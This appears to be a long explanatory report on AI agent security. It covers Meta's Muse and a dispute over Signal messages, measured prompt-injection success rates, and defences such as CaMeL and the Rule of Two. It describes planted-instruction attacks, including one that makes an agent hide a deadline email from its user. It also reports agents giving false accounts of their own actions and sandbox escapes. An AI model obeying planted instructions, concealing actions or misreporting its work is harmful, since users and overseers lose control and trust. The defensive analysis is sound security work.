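Meta rejected the accusation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that Muse can read Messages only if the user switches on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said that even a bug in Muse could not bypass the Mac's protection, and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

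Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse was not in the Mac's list of apps with that permission. According to Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Aten had also declined to connect Messages but later found the connection switched on in Muse's settings. Heer found the story confusing because Aten did not clearly describe the circumstances.

Aten may have granted a permission and forgotten it, Muse's settings may have been misleading, or there may have been a bug. The row number could mean that Muse had copied every message up to that row, or only that it had recorded where the newest messages began. Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* later reported that Meta had described the incident as a bug, but this doesn't match what Stone and Singleton said in September.

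### An agent's account of its own actions

Aten asked Muse what it had done, which was the simplest way to find out, but Meta itself said the answer was false. This is a problem for anyone who uses an agent, because it is natural to ask such questions in a chat window and the answers sound informed.

The model's answer may be accurate if its context records the tool calls and the source of each piece of text. Without that record, the model produces an explanation that fits the question. It might plausibly write that it read the notifications, because that is a reasonable guess about how an app would learn of a message.

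In November, notifications turned out to be the real route on Android. The same explanation was wrong about Aten's Mac, according to Meta, so hearing it from Muse would not have helped a user tell the two cases apart.

An agent's false reports about its own actions can make it look better or worse than it was. The OpenClaw agent Ash claimed a deletion that had not happened, while Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent confessed to violating an instruction that may no longer have been in its context. When the Meta employee asked about the message on childcare, Muse admitted that it had no good explanation and suggested ignoring the message, but this did not rule out a leak.

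Better evidence comes from outside the model. The operating system's settings show which permissions an app has now, and a log kept by ordinary software can show which tool calls the agent made. A test that others can repeat, such as Reuters's, shows what the agent can do. A company's statement about its own logs is also better evidence than the agent's answer, but users can't check it, and the company has a reason to present the facts favourably. Few people would think to search a database on their own computer, as Aten did.

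### Microsoft Recall as a precedent

Microsoft had faced a similar dispute two years earlier. On 20 May 2024 it announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and stores it in a database on the computer. Users could search the database for a half-remembered web page or document, but it could also hold passwords, bank details and messages that the sender had set to disappear.

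After heavy criticism from security experts, Microsoft withdrew and reworked Recall. The feature had been on by default, but in the new version users had to switch it on and log in with Windows Hello, the system's identity check. Microsoft also added filters for passwords and bank data, according to Playtech's *Signal blochează funcția Microsoft Recall pe Windows 11*. Microsoft released Recall to the public in April 2025, although some parts still did not work properly, as Help Net Security's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations* (2025) noted.

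Signal was not satisfied, and on 21 May 2025 its developer Joshua Lund announced that it would block all screenshots of its window on Windows 11 (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). It used a marker that film services use to prevent copying. The block could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight, so Signal let users turn it off after a warning. Lund complained that Microsoft had given developers no better tool, although Recall already left out private browsing windows by default.

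Recall kept its database on the user's computer, whereas Muse works in Meta's cloud. Lund argued that local storage isn't automatically safe, because other software on the computer might misuse the data. But with local storage, fewer people outside the home can get at the messages.

Critics of Recall objected before its public release, so Microsoft could change the default before most people had the feature. By the time Reuters published its tests of Muse, millions of people had already installed it and chosen their permissions.

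### Apple's new Mac permissions

Apple announced on 2 October, without naming any company, that it would tighten Full Disk Access because some developers were using it in ways that users did not fully understand. According to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant this access, and some people run their agents on a separate computer to avoid the risk.

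The details followed on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Until then, a single permission had let an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. Apple split it into one permission for assistive technology and another for apps that automate tasks. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* explains that the second lets users choose which apps an agent may reach, such as Mail but not Messages. Users can also require an app to ask for permission every time, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another. A new warning for Full Disk Access describes the risks and encourages users to share only particular folders.

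These changes make agents and other software more work to use. Early testers complained that they could not dismiss the indicator, even for window managers and other tools they trusted, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). People who see a warning many times a day may stop reading it.

Developers' more basic objection is that permissions are too broad. A file search program may need only the names and locations of files, but it still has to request access to their contents. In *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de, developers ask for permissions that allow only reading or that expire after a set time. Unlike a warning, these would reduce what an agent can do.

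Apple's update is only a partial fix, though Reuters wrote that the update "effectively closed the pathway" its tests had found. According to mid-November reports, the public release was expected in December. The changes apply only to new requests, so someone who gave Muse wide access in October keeps that setting until they change it. Even a well-informed user who grants access today can't prevent a planted instruction from making Muse misuse it, and the other people in the conversation still have no say.

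Developers of assistive technology can ask to keep the old arrangement, so Apple also has to decide who qualifies. An AI agent that operates a computer for someone with a tremor is also an assistive tool. A narrow definition could make the computer harder to use for people who depend on these tools, while a broad one may let many agents keep the old arrangement.

### Signal's screenshot default

On 20 November Signal extended its screenshot block to phones, mainly targeting their built-in assistants, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini. Whittaker warned that once an assistant captures what is on the screen, Signal no longer controls the text.

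| Device | What Signal does | Cost to users | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone with iOS 27 | blocks screenshots in the app by default | no screenshots unless the user pauses or disables the block | content that an agent finds in files |
| Android phone | turns on the block when it detects an assistant reading the screen | the same | notifications, files, and phones on which detection fails |
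| Mac | offers no reliable block | users must exclude Signal from Siri by hand | screenshots and accessibility access by other agents |

A user who wants to keep a screenshot of a threat or an address can pause the iPhone block for ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*. During that time, their contacts' messages are exposed too. On every device, the block protects only the user's own copy of a conversation. If another participant has switched it off, an assistant can read the same messages on that person's device, according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*.

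The new default does not block either method Muse used in Reuters' tests. On Android, Muse read notifications, which the screenshot block does not cover. On the Mac, it used screenshots and accessibility access, and Signal has no reliable protection there. The default helps against assistants that read a phone's screen, but anyone worried about Muse also has to check its permissions.

Agents may also come to depend less on the screen. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), Gu, Jiang and colleagues gave programming agents access to Android through text commands alone. The best agent, Claude Code, completed 71.8 percent of the tasks in a standard test without screenshots. The commands can also reach notification logs and other information that no screen displays. The researchers used a connection meant for developers, so this is not how Muse works, but the result shows the limits of a defence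 based on screenshots.

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to provide a documented way for apps to keep AI out of their screen content, files and notifications. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has made a similar request. iOS 27.2 already lets users list apps that Siri AI may not read, according to It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*. But this protects only people who find the setting, and it applies only to Apple's assistant.

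Letting developers block agents from their apps would protect users who never open the settings. It could also prevent people from getting help they want with their messages, such as a blind person who prefers an agent to a screen reader. A fairer version would let the app block agents by default and let the user allow a specific one. People who write to that user would still depend on the user's choice, and they couldn't see whether an agent had been allowed.

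## How often assistants obey planted instructions in tests

The attacks on Copilot and Gemini showed that planted instructions can work, but not how often they do. To measure this, researchers run an assistant through hundreds or thousands of staged tasks and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted. Rates published since 2024 range from 0 to more than 90 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in how hard the attacker tried, so readers need a description of the test to interpret a rate.

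### How a test works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, set out a design that researchers still use. They simulated an office account, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and filled them with invented data. A test case in the office account might run like this:

1. The agent receives an ordinary user task, such as counting the day's appointments.
2. The researchers have planted an instruction in material that the agent will read along the way, for example in a calendar entry. It tells the agent to send a security code from the mailbox to an outside address.
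3. The agent works through the task with tool calls, as it would for a real user.
4. A program inspects the simulated accounts. If the code went to the outside address, the attack succeeded.
5. Another program checks whether the user got the right number of appointments.

Ordinary code does both checks, because a language model judge might obey the planted instruction too. The researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The office account's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 cases, and the four environments together have 629.

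An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so AgentDojo also checks whether the agent completes the user's task. It reports three figures: how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

In 2024, even the best models completed less than 66 percent of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25 percent of cases, and adding a separate program to detect planted text reduced this to 8 percent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found unsurprising because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

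### What has replaced AgentDojo

AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and researchers ran it on 13 models for *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). But its standard attack has become too easy for the best models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 11 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. Reflection AI ran its own versions of AgentDojo and of a successor, AgentDyn, testing each model with and without a short standing instruction to treat retrieved text as data and ignore any commands in it.

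| Model | AgentDojo version | With the instruction | AgentDyn version | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
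| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

A few sentences of instruction greatly reduced most of these rates, usually with little harm to performance on the user's tasks. However, every attack in this test used the same message, which posed as the user. The results show that many current models can resist a well-known trick, especially after a warning, but they provide little evidence of how the models would handle a different attack.

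Reflection AI also paid the security firm Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that can try up to 200 times per scenario and change its approach. Gray Swan used different agent software, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Shade's individual attempts rarely worked, but by continuing to try, it could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

The rate also depends on how researchers judge success. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of several model families, 19.6 percent of attacked runs counted as compromised when a language model judged them, and 15.4 percent when a set of fixed rules was used. Some tests give the attacker much more control. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wrote the user's messages as well as planting text, and average success rates were as high as 93.9 percent on OpenClaw, Claude Code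 and two other agent programs. That figure therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a stranger's email is to an ordinary user.

### Two public competitions

In a public red-teaming competition, outsiders attack models for prize money and can learn from each failure. Gray Swan organised a large one in spring 2025 with support from AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar competition held in late 2025.

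| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| What participants could do | type to the agent or plant instructions | plant instructions only |

In the spring competition, planted instructions succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, while instructions that participants typed to the agent succeeded in 5.7 percent. These rates are higher than the one in the table because they are per session, and a session can contain several attempts. The difference between the two methods was largest for forbidden actions, at 36.8 percent for planted instructions and 4.2 percent for typed ones.

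The organisers then tested 19 models with 4,700 of the successful attacks. With one attempt, the attacks worked in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they worked in nearly all scenarios for most models. The results therefore show what a well-informed attacker could do with a collection of proven methods.

In the later competition, an attack usually counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user saw a normal summary and had no reason to look for the missing message.

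Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the assistants took the harmful action, because an attack also had to be hidden to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in roughly 16 percent of attempts, but its answer met the conditions for hiding the attack in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 took the action in about 2 percent of attempts, a rate inferred from the published figures.

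Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final count and Opus 4.5 in 13. The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded on one model and reran them on others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates of 44 to 81 percent depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who gets past the most resistant model is therefore likely to get past many others.

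The participants had an easier job than most real attackers because they saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But an attacker who writes to thousands of users of the same assistant doesn't need a high success rate. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times with newer models. In November 2026 it was also running a three-week contest against agents in the software customers use, which should give a better idea of the risk to them.

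### A hundred tests of Apple's model

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, runs partly on a small model on the phone or computer. RSAC, the organisation behind a large security conference, tried to manipulate this model 100 times and succeeded 76 times, according to Fox News. Its researchers used text designed to confuse the model and disguised their instructions to get them past filters.

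With 100 tests, chance alone could move the result by about eight percentage points in either direction. More importantly, RSAC measured whether an attacker could manipulate the model's response, and manipulating a response is less serious than stealing a user's data. The damage would depend on the app using the model. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and a million people had apps that might be exposed, but found no public evidence of real attacks.

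RSAC told Apple about the problem on 15 October 2025, and Apple later strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Keeping data on the device doesn't protect it from planted instructions, because a local model can follow instructions in a malicious message just as a model in a data centre can.

### Figures from the developers

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several companies' models on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

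| Model | Developer | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | not quoted | 20.8% |

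Anthropic published this comparison and ranked first in it, which is a reason for some caution. But the ranking is plausible, because Claude models also did best in the late 2025 competition, where participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, and other companies that build agents on the model may not have the same safeguards.

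Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. It also warned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases.

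Developers often choose cheaper models for routine work such as sorting email, so the resistance of these models matters too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer-use tests against attackers who adapted. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when operating a graphical interface. Most of these tests left out the production safeguards.

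OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 contained no figures on how much more often attacks succeed when attackers keep trying, according to VentureBeat. The OpenAI results in the table above therefore come from a competitor's document. Dziemian and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro after their competition, and 16 percent of the collected attacks worked on it, compared with 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That test reused attacks written for other models, so nobody had looked for weaknesses specific to Gemini 3 Pro.

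These rates may not hold for a finished product, because a model's standing instructions can change its behaviour as much as the choice of model can. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) studied ordinary phishing emails, which are designed to deceive people. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1 percent of them when its instructions emphasised security and 97 percent when they emphasised efficiency. Planted instructions are a different threat, but a company could similarly weaken a resistant model by telling it to act quickly and not bother the user.

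### The effect of repeated attempts

Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1 percent of the time in an earlier test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as still a meaningful risk. An attacker who can keep trying has a much higher chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, regardless of what happened before. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

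This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks on that model, which readers can compare with what independence would predict.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

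The last figure matches the earlier example only by coincidence, because the success rate for a single attempt was almost five times as high here. The measured rates rise more slowly than predicted, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. As an extreme case, suppose that attacks work 20 percent of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never work in the rest. The average success rate would still be 1 percent, but 100 attempts per scenario would succeed in only about 5 percent of scenarios.

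Attempts may also not be independent, because an attacker who sees how the assistant responds can improve the next one, so the chance of success may rise each time. Real attackers don't always get this feedback. Someone who sends an email, for example, usually can't see what the recipient's assistant did with it, but they can open their own account with the same assistant and practise there.

Outcomes are also not independent when an attacker sends the same text to many people. If such emails work 1 percent of the time, sending one to 10,000 people produces 100 victims on average. But the recipients' assistants may run on the same model, so one text could work on almost none of them and another on several thousand. An attacker can test several texts first and send the one that works.

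Repeated failures also give defenders a chance to notice the attack, if someone records and examines them. A provider may see thousands of similar emails fail before one succeeds, while an individual user will probably see nothing.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

Published defences have often looked more effective than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that they did much worse when attackers adapted to them. It is unclear whether developers can ever fully stop assistants from obeying planted instructions or can only make it less likely.

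The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, is pessimistic about prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, one of its technical directors, who publishes as David C, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack. The attacker enters part of a database command in a field meant for something like a surname, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data through separate channels, which language models lack.

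David C thinks that marking text as untrusted and training models to ignore commands in it can't fully make up for this. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that someone with less access can trick into using its access on their behalf.

A database never needs to run a surname as a command, but a user may tell an assistant to do whatever the dentist asks in an email. The assistant then has to decide which requests in the email serve the user. Even a model with a separate channel for outside text would have to make this judgement, and it could get it wrong.

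OpenAI has made similar admissions while selling products that depend on managing the risk. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), it calls resistance to prompt injection a "hard, open problem" and expects the work to continue, as it does with scams on the web. The company had not yet seen many attackers use the technique. A month later, it acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

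OpenAI says it wants its systems to be as reliable and safe as a trustworthy colleague who knows about security. This standard is more realistic than perfection, since people also receive honest and dishonest requests through the same channels. Litvak cites studies in which about 9 to 20 percent of people fell for simulated phishing emails. An assistant that resists skilled attackers 98 percent of the time might already handle email more safely than many employees.

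An assistant would need a much lower failure rate than an employee to be equally safe, because an attacker can rehearse on one copy of a model and exploit the same weaknesses in the others. With employees, the attacker has no exact copy to rehearse on, and a trick that fools one person may fail on the next.

Many newer models resist planted instructions better than their predecessors, which is the strongest evidence for optimism. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5, two months later. DeepSeek's V4 Flash obeyed the standard AgentDojo attack in 17.9 percent of cases, and its successor never did. Some of this progress may be specific to the tests, because developers can train on attack data that Gray Swan shares from its competitions. Such training still helps users if real attackers use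 similar methods.

Newer models don't always resist planted instructions much better than older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance, and they think a developer's training methods matter more.

Even if a developer eliminated the problem, proving it would be hard. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). For Reflection AI's 949 attempts per model, this limit is about 0.3 percent. To show that fewer than one in a million attempts succeeds, testers would need about three million attempts with no successes, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

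A complete fix within the model therefore seems unlikely soon, but reducing an attacker's chance of success from 20 percent to 2 percent is still worthwhile. The acceptable level of risk depends on what the assistant can do. A user might accept 2 percent for an assistant that summarises newsletters but not for one that can empty a bank account. David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and not to use a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

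## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Developers can't count on a model to resist every planted instruction or avoid every mistake, but they can limit what happens when it fails. The software around the model carries out the tool calls, so it can block them. If a connector can only read a mailbox, nothing in an email can make the assistant delete messages through it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. A deterministic control is a fixed rule in ordinary code, such as a list of sites that an agent can visit. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier trained to recognise planted text, catches only some attacks. The group recommends that developers use both rather than rely on detection alone.

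### Permissions, caps and other limits

The simplest precaution is to withhold access that a task doesn't need. Meta lets users decide whether Muse can only read their email or also send it. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which a browsing agent works without the user's accounts but can still do tasks such as looking up a dentist's opening hours. But many permissions are too coarse to prevent misuse. For example, an agent that can email the user's partner can usually email anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid login may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there.

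A confirmation step asks the user to approve an action just before the assistant takes it, so the user can catch both planted instructions and ordinary mistakes. It doesn't help if the user doesn't read the request, and an assistant working overnight has to wait until morning for approval.

Spending caps limit the loss from bad purchases but don't improve an assistant's choices. A cap of 50 dollars per purchase still lets an assistant spend 1,000 dollars in 20 purchases, whereas a cap of 50 dollars per month limits the total. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because a model that is only told its budget can lose track of it or follow a planted instruction to ignore it.

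A sandbox protects the rest of the user's computer, the provider and its other customers. It does much less to protect the accounts the user has connected, because connectors are designed to reach outside the sandbox. An agent in a perfect sandbox could still send the user's tax return to a stranger from the user's own email account. Sandboxes also have to be configured correctly. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

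Activity logs help people find out what went wrong. Ordinary software has to write these logs, because a model's account of its own actions is unreliable, and the agent must not be able to edit them. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, call for agents to have observable actions and plans, well-defined human controllers and carefully limited powers. Logs alone do not prevent problems, and few users will read them unless they already suspect one.

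Being able to undo an action limits the harm from any error that the user notices in time. An agent can move emails to the trash instead of deleting them, and can wait briefly before sending one so the user can cancel. Meta advertises free returns on eligible items that Muse buys through Link, a payment service from Stripe. Free returns wouldn't have helped the Meta employee who reported that Muse had made a non-refundable Airbnb booking.

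### How CaMeL handles an email

An ordinary agent reads a stranger's email and chooses its next tool call in the same context. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that separates these two jobs. It builds on a proposal by Simon Willison in which one model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send their accountant a summary of this week's emails from their insurer. An attacker posing as the insurer has sent an email with a planted instruction to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

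1. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, gets a summary from the reading model, looks up the accountant in the user's contacts and sends the summary.
2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. The search returns the insurer's real emails and the fake one, and the interpreter stores their text where the planning model can't see it.
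3. The reading model summarises the emails. Even if it follows the planted instruction, it has no tool for opening bank statements or sending anything.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. The address came from the user's contacts. The summary came from emails, so the interpreter still treats it as untrusted.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks it against security rules. One rule might be that text from the mailbox can go only to people the user has named. The accountant qualifies, so the interpreter sends the summary.

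The bank statements are safe because the program had no step for opening them and the email couldn't add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. It means the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions.

The rules in step 5 matter most when the plan takes a recipient from an email. If the user says "send the contract to whoever asked for it", an attacker could supply the address without changing the plan. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted message, so a rule can make it block the email or prompt the user to confirm it.

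CaMeL doesn't check whether the content is true. The fake email could still make the reading model include a false account number in the summary, and the accountant might then pay the attacker. An attacker can also influence which part of a plan runs. When the user has asked the assistant to cancel the policy if the premium has gone up, a fake email about a higher premium could trigger the cancellation. This wouldn't violate control-flow integrity, because the user had authorised both outcomes.

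### Protection and lost tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models in a version of AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel agency. They divided the tools among specialised agents and had a central agent assign the work. They also built multi-CaMeL, an extension that protects messages between agents. The table gives attack success rates in 949 cases per model.

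| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the same gap in how agents pass text to each other. In one case, the user wanted feedback sent to two people about their websites, and one site contained a planted instruction. The central agent's planning model never received the site's text, but the central agent included text derived from the site in its message to the Slack agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. Multi-CaMeL sends such text separately, so the Slack agent's planning model receives only an instruction to deliver "the provided content".

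This gap matters for real products, because Muse and Gemini also divide work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such group can lose control-flow integrity if it has a tool that returns untrusted data, even when every agent has this protection.

CaMeL made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average across all models and by another 0.85 points for the strongest two.

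Many of these failures come from planning in advance. The planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so the researchers first had to describe the exact format of every tool's output. A developer can do this for a calendar but not for every website or letter. Some requests also can't have a fixed plan. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the school's email requires, the assistant has to read the email before choosing its next step. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents need to be able to revise their plans, but acknowledges that untrusted data can then influence those plans.

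In this test, GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and showed no measured gain in security, because none of the attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Gray Swan's benchmark showed that an attacker who adapts can still succeed against GPT-5.5. The case for CaMeL is that it can block attacks nobody has thought of yet. The test isn't fully independent, since one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped develop CaMeL and now works for an AI security company. The researchers also ran the tests without the data rules from step 5, so the results show only how well the fixed plans worked.

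### The Rule of Two

A developer who can't rebuild an agent around CaMeL can still avoid dangerous combinations of access. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

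In one permitted combination, a research assistant can read any website and fill in forms, but it works in a sandboxed browser without the user's logins or private files. An instruction planted on a website might ruin the research, but the attacker would have little to steal.

An email agent that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies on its own has all three properties, so the rule forbids it. The developer could limit it to email from trusted senders, or require a person to approve each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. Meta allows an agent with all three properties only if it is supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

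The rule goes further than Willison's three conditions for data theft, because the last property includes changing something as well as sending data out. It should therefore cover the invitation that made Gemini open a window, provided the developer counts a window as a sensitive system. If not, the agent has only two of the properties, and the rule permits it to open windows on its own.

Memory also makes the rule harder to follow. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, but if the agent loads notes from an earlier session, it can also load text an attacker planted in them. To follow the rule properly, a developer would have to track which memories came from untrusted sources, much as CaMeL's interpreter tracks the sources of data within a task.

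Meta also acknowledged that the rule would be hard to apply to background agents, since asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Ten months later it launched Muse, a background agent that has all three properties and therefore needs supervision under Meta's rule.

### What the companies built

Meta, Google and OpenAI combined several of these methods in their 2026 agents. The table summarises the companies' own claims, except for the details on payments by Dots, which come from Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*.

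| | Muse | Gemini's Task mode | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | a separate virtual machine for each user | a separate virtual machine for each account | a cloud computer for each Dot |
| Automatic checks | Sentinel must approve all internet traffic | filters for planted instructions, limits on links | a separate check before a Dot acts |
| User approval | sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases | critical steps, such as purchases | purchases, with custom rules for what a Dot can do alone |
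| Payment | a one-time card number | digital tokens on supported cards, optional spending cap | ChatGPT Wallet, with a biometric check |

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta's engineers assumed the company's agent, Muse, might be under attack. Muse and the programs it uses run in a closed-off part of a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. Even administrator rights in that part don't extend to the rest of the machine. Security programs run outside it, including Sentinel, which controls all of Muse's communication with the outside world.

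According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, Muse works with placeholders instead of passwords, and separate software inserts the real credentials as a request leaves the machine. A planted instruction therefore can't make the model reveal a password. The instruction could still make Muse misuse a logged-in account, and Sentinel or the user would have to notice the misuse. If a language model makes some of Sentinel's decisions, a skilled attacker might fool Sentinel too.

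The sandbox itself had serious weaknesses shortly before the launch. Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio* reports that the news site 404 Media obtained internal documents about flaws that let Muse escape its virtual machine. One could have let criminals use the agent to reach Meta's databases. Engineers worked nights and weekends and fixed the flaws without delaying the launch. At least one flaw was in Linux, the operating system that Muse's machines run on, so Meta's isolation also depends on software it doesn't fully control.

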